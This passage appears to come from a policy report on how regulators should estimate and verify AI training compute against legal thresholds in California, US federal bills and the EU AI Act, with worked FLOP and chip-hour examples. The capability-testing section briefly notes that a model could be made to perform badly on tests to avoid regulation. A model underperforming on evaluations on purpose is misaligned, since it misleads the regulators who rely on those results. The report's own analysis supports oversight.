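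By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims can conflict, because outsiders can't verify a developer's early plan for a model's size and data, and a cloud company can confirm chip-hours only after the chips have run.

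Some developers couldn't apply the test even with perfect records of their own work. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has not disclosed how much compute it used, so the company can't work out the model's total compute. A meter on the company's own chips wouldn't help, because most of the computation took place in Alibaba's data centres.

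Congress has not passed a law on the subject. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The bipartisan sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious candidate. If CAISI capped compute, an inaccurate estimate could decide whether a company was allowed to train a model, whereas in the EU it decides only which duties apply.

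Federal policymakers haven't agreed on a threshold either. An earlier federal draft largely followed the states' definition of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bill that Anthropic circulated in October would set the threshold at 10²⁵, according to a post by the investor David Sacks reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected that this would eventually cover much smaller companies.

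### What should decide the method

Six questions matter most when a regulator chooses what to require.

| Question | A calculation is enough if | The regulator needs more if |
|---|---|---|
| Do the recorded inputs determine the answer? | The model reads a known number of tokens | Models write much of the training data |
| How close is the threshold? | No plausible error would change the result | An ordinary error would change it |
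| When is the figure needed? | Before training | After training, when logs exist |
| Might the developer deceive? | It is a known company that risks a large fine | It might hide whole training runs |
| What must stay secret? | The regulator may see the model's size and data | The regulator may see only hours or a yes-or-no answer |
| What would metering cost? | More than a wrong answer would | Less than a wrong answer would |

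A regulator should usually first consider how far a model's estimated training compute is from the threshold, because this can make the other questions irrelevant. The regulator doesn't need to settle a dispute about utilization if every plausible value gives the same legal result. This doesn't work if the developer is deceptive, since leaving out a whole training run can make any model appear far below the threshold.

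### A plain model far below the line

For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of existing text, the simple formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fourteenth of the EU's upper threshold. Counting attention could add 31%, as it apparently did in one estimate for a Llama model of this size, but the total would still be less than a tenth of the threshold.

A regulator should require only a calculation from the architecture here. The developer should keep a record of the number of tokens in each training phase (including repeats) and the lengths of the texts, along with the file that specifies the model's structure.

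Chip-hours would be an easy additional check. At 40% utilization, the larger estimate corresponds to about 660,000 hours on H100 chips. Even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed the whole time, they could have performed only 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the reported hours are complete, they are enough to show that the model is under the threshold. A developer that wanted to keep its parameter and token counts secret could submit the hours instead.

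### A model at 9 × 10²⁴

If the simple formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model, the EU's margin would allow a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The formula isn't good enough for this model. If attention added 7.3%, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, the total would be 9.66 × 10²⁴. Another 5% for later stages of training would make it 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

The regulator should require a detailed calculation for each phase that states the uncertainty of each input, and a record of chip-hours for each job. The developer should also keep its training code and some saved copies of the model, so that someone else could repeat part of the run.

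Records of GPU-hours are more useful for finding a missing training stage than for settling a difference of 11%. At 40% utilization, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 6.3 million H100-hours. If the scheduler shows 9 million, the extra 2.7 million hours are enough for another 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer might attribute them to discarded experiments, which the EU doesn't count, but they might also be from a training stage that the developer left out.

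The regulator could avoid relying on the developer's utilization figure by having the training code run briefly on a similar cluster. A 16-minute test on 8,192 chips would use about 2,200 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the test would cost about $4,400, compared with $12.6 million for the original training run. The regulator would still have to find out how long the chips stood idle during the real run, because idle time alone could account for several percent.

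A simpler approach is to require the developer to notify whenever its estimate plus its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. A developer that could justify an uncertainty of 5% would have an upper figure of 9.45 × 10²⁴ and would not have to notify, but with the same estimate and an uncertainty of 30%, it would.

This rule would give developers a reason to keep good records, but it would also impose duties on the developers of some models that are actually below the threshold. Developers might understate their uncertainty, so the regulator would have to check the evidence for the uncertainty they report. The EU would probably need to change the law to adopt the rule, because the AI Act's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

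### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The next example is a dense model with 100 billion parameters. A different model, with 400 billion parameters, generates private training text for it, and the developer keeps only part of that text. Later, the smaller model generates 16 answers to each question, and the developer trains it on the best one.

| Stage | Training compute |
|---|---|
| The larger model writes 5 trillion tokens | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
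| The new model trains on 5 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The new model writes 16 trillion tokens of answers | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The new model trains on the best 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

For the 6 trillion tokens the new model trained on, the formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the total.

A careless chip-hour estimate can be just as wrong in the other direction. Suppose the H100s reached 40% utilization in training but only 10% while generating text, so that training took 2.5 million chip-hours and generating text took about 20 million. If the developer applied 40% to all the chip-hours, it would get 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the true figure.

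The geometric mean of the two wrong estimates is 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is correct only by luck. If the chips had reached 20% while writing, the true total would have been the same, but the mean would have been 8.0 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

A regulator should require both methods here, with a separate calculation and utilization figure for each stage. The developer needs to record how many tokens each model generated, including discarded ones, and how many answers the new model gave to each question. It should also label every job in the scheduler, because nearly 90% of the chip-hours in this example went into generating text, and failing to report that work would leave 20 million chip-hours unexplained.

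The rule should also clarify whether developers must count the compute used to run a model that scores answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train such a model, but its guidelines don't mention the compute used to run it. If a scoring model with 100 billion parameters processed all 16 trillion tokens, that would take another 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This compute probably counts under the general principle that developers should include whatever contributed to the model's capabilities.

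If a trustworthy operation counter existed, it would be more useful for this kind of training than for the plain model, just as stack instruments are more useful for nitrous oxide than for carbon dioxide from coal.

### Notice before training starts

A training run can't be measured before it happens, so advance notice has to rest on a calculation. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate when they plan the work and allocate the chips, and Erben and colleagues would have them give notice at the same stage. In California, a developer becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations.

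A developer might plan to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens and reserve 4,096 H100s for 90 days. The simple formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training run. The reserved chips would perform 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.26 × 10²⁵ at 40%.

The regulator should ask for a calculation from the planned model and data, given as a range, and for the chip reservation as supporting evidence. The reservation is useful because a developer is unlikely to pay for far more chips than it expects to need, whereas it can change the token count in a plan in seconds. In this example, the reservation would be a good reason to ask what the chips will do if the training run finishes early.

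The developer should keep the dated plan, every later change to it and a running total of compute. If the developer decided halfway through training to use 9 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion, the estimate would rise to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would have to notify the Commission. The Commission wants developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout a model's life, because later training by the same developer counts toward the same model.

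After training, the developer can replace the planned inputs with recorded ones. Comparing the plan with the result would also show the regulator how accurate advance estimates usually are, and so whether a 30% margin is sensible.

### A limit agreed between rival states

The case for requiring measurement is strongest in an agreement between states that distrust each other. A government that wanted to break a limit could falsify the records of a declared training run or hide a run, and fines would not deter it.

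But measuring total computation may not be precise enough to detect a forbidden training run. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100s and has agreed not to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train any model. In a year, its chips could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in BF16, so a run that reached the limit would need only 3.2% of their capacity. In the experiments on single A100 chips, power readings could have missed hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity, even under the most favourable assumptions. If the same share applied to the whole country, it would amount to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations a year, nearly twice the limit.

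Inspectors should therefore require a complete inventory of chips, meters that the host country can't alter, and a calculation for each declared run. The host would have to keep the training code, the data and regular saved copies of each model, so that inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted hardware. Inspectors could then subtract the calculated work from the metered total to find how much the declared runs don't explain.

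Trustworthy meters are probably years away, so an agreement that had to start soon should limit something inspectors can check directly, such as the number of chips at a site or the speed of the connections between them. These limits are cruder than a limit on FLOP and would block some harmless work, but they would be harder for a government to evade with false paperwork.

Secrecy is also harder to protect than in domestic regulation. A company can show its records to a regulator bound by confidentiality rules, but a government may not want a rival's inspectors to see any model or data. The checks might therefore have to take place on site, with only the result leaving the building.

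### When two estimates disagree

Suppose a calculation from a model's architecture gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a chip-hour estimate gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could respond in three ways.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | No figure until someone explains the gap | It takes time and skilled staff |
| Use the higher figure | 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold | It penalises developers whose chips were idle more than they assumed |
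| Use the geometric mean | 1.04 × 10²⁵, above the threshold | A small change to one input can reverse the result |

Averaging would let a developer lower its total here too. If it had assumed 36% utilization instead of 40%, the mean would have been 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

Taking the higher figure removes that opportunity as long as the other estimate is higher. But if the rule applied only to developers with two estimates, it would discourage developers from making a second, so the regulator would have to require both from every developer near the threshold.

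When the two estimates differ by enough to matter, the best rule is for the regulator to investigate. If the calculation is uncertain by 5% and the chip-hour estimate by 20%, and their errors are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about √(5² + 20²), or 21%. A gap of 33% is too large to put down to ordinary error. Ordinary error could explain a gap of 15%, so investigating it would probably waste time unless the model was very close to the threshold.

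The regulator could also ignore many large gaps between estimates. If the estimates were 3 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, the developer would have the same duties either way, so no one would need to decide which figure is right. The developer should still explain the difference in its documentation, because an unexplained gap may be a sign of poor records.

During an investigation, the regulator could provisionally use the higher figure. Otherwise a developer could delay extra duties for months by answering slowly. If the developer then showed that the extra hours were idle time, the regulator could return to the lower figure.

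If a gap between calculated and measured emissions stays unexplained in the EU's carbon market, the operator reports the figure measured at the stack. Rules on AI training compute have no equivalent figure to use, because both estimates of compute are calculations.

### Which method should come first

A cloud company can confirm chip-hours, and they include work the developer forgot to put in its formula. Chip-hours are therefore a good first requirement when the main worry is an omitted stage of training, or when the developer refuses to reveal its architecture.

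The architecture-based estimate counts what the EU's rule counts and is available before training. Its main weakness is the token count, which outsiders find difficult to check. That weakness seems acceptable for a known company that has to keep records and faces fines for false ones, so the architecture-based estimate is the better main method there.

There is also a good argument for letting developers choose their method, as the EU does now. The Commission thinks listing everything that counts as training is infeasible because techniques change so quickly. A method written into law in 2023 might have omitted most of the compute in the reinforcement learning example. A small developer may also have good records for one method and poor records for the other.

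The danger is that developers will work out both figures and report the lower one. If two unbiased methods each have an independent, normally distributed error of typical size σ, the lower of the two results is too low on average by

σ / √π ≈ 0.56 × σ

With a typical error of 15%, that is about 8%, even though neither method is biased and the developer hasn't falsified anything. A regulator could prevent this without prescribing a method by requiring each developer to choose one before training starts, write it down, and explain any later change. Power stations already commit to a method this way when they submit a monitoring plan.

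### Testing capabilities instead

Some critics would rely less on compute. The AI Act's upper threshold is meant to identify models with the most advanced capabilities, and a test would measure those capabilities directly. It could also identify powerful models that took little compute to train, such as the distilled models that Curl warns could fall below California's threshold.

But tests can't give a regulator notice before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. Their results also depend on which questions the tester asks and how much effort goes into getting good answers, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to make its model perform badly. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They would use it to select the 10 to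 20 most advanced models for closer examination.

Regulators could also regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a certain amount. An auditor could check spending with ordinary financial methods and wouldn't have to divide a cluster's work among models. California already does this in part, because its strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a revenue test can include the wrong companies. Curl points out that Airbnb might qualify if it fine-tuned a large enough open model for customer service.

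The EU already considers both compute and capabilities when deciding which models pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can submit test results to argue that its model isn't one of the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with weak results therefore has a better chance of avoiding the extra duties than one at 10²⁶. This means the accuracy of the compute figure can still matter after the developer has notified the Commission.
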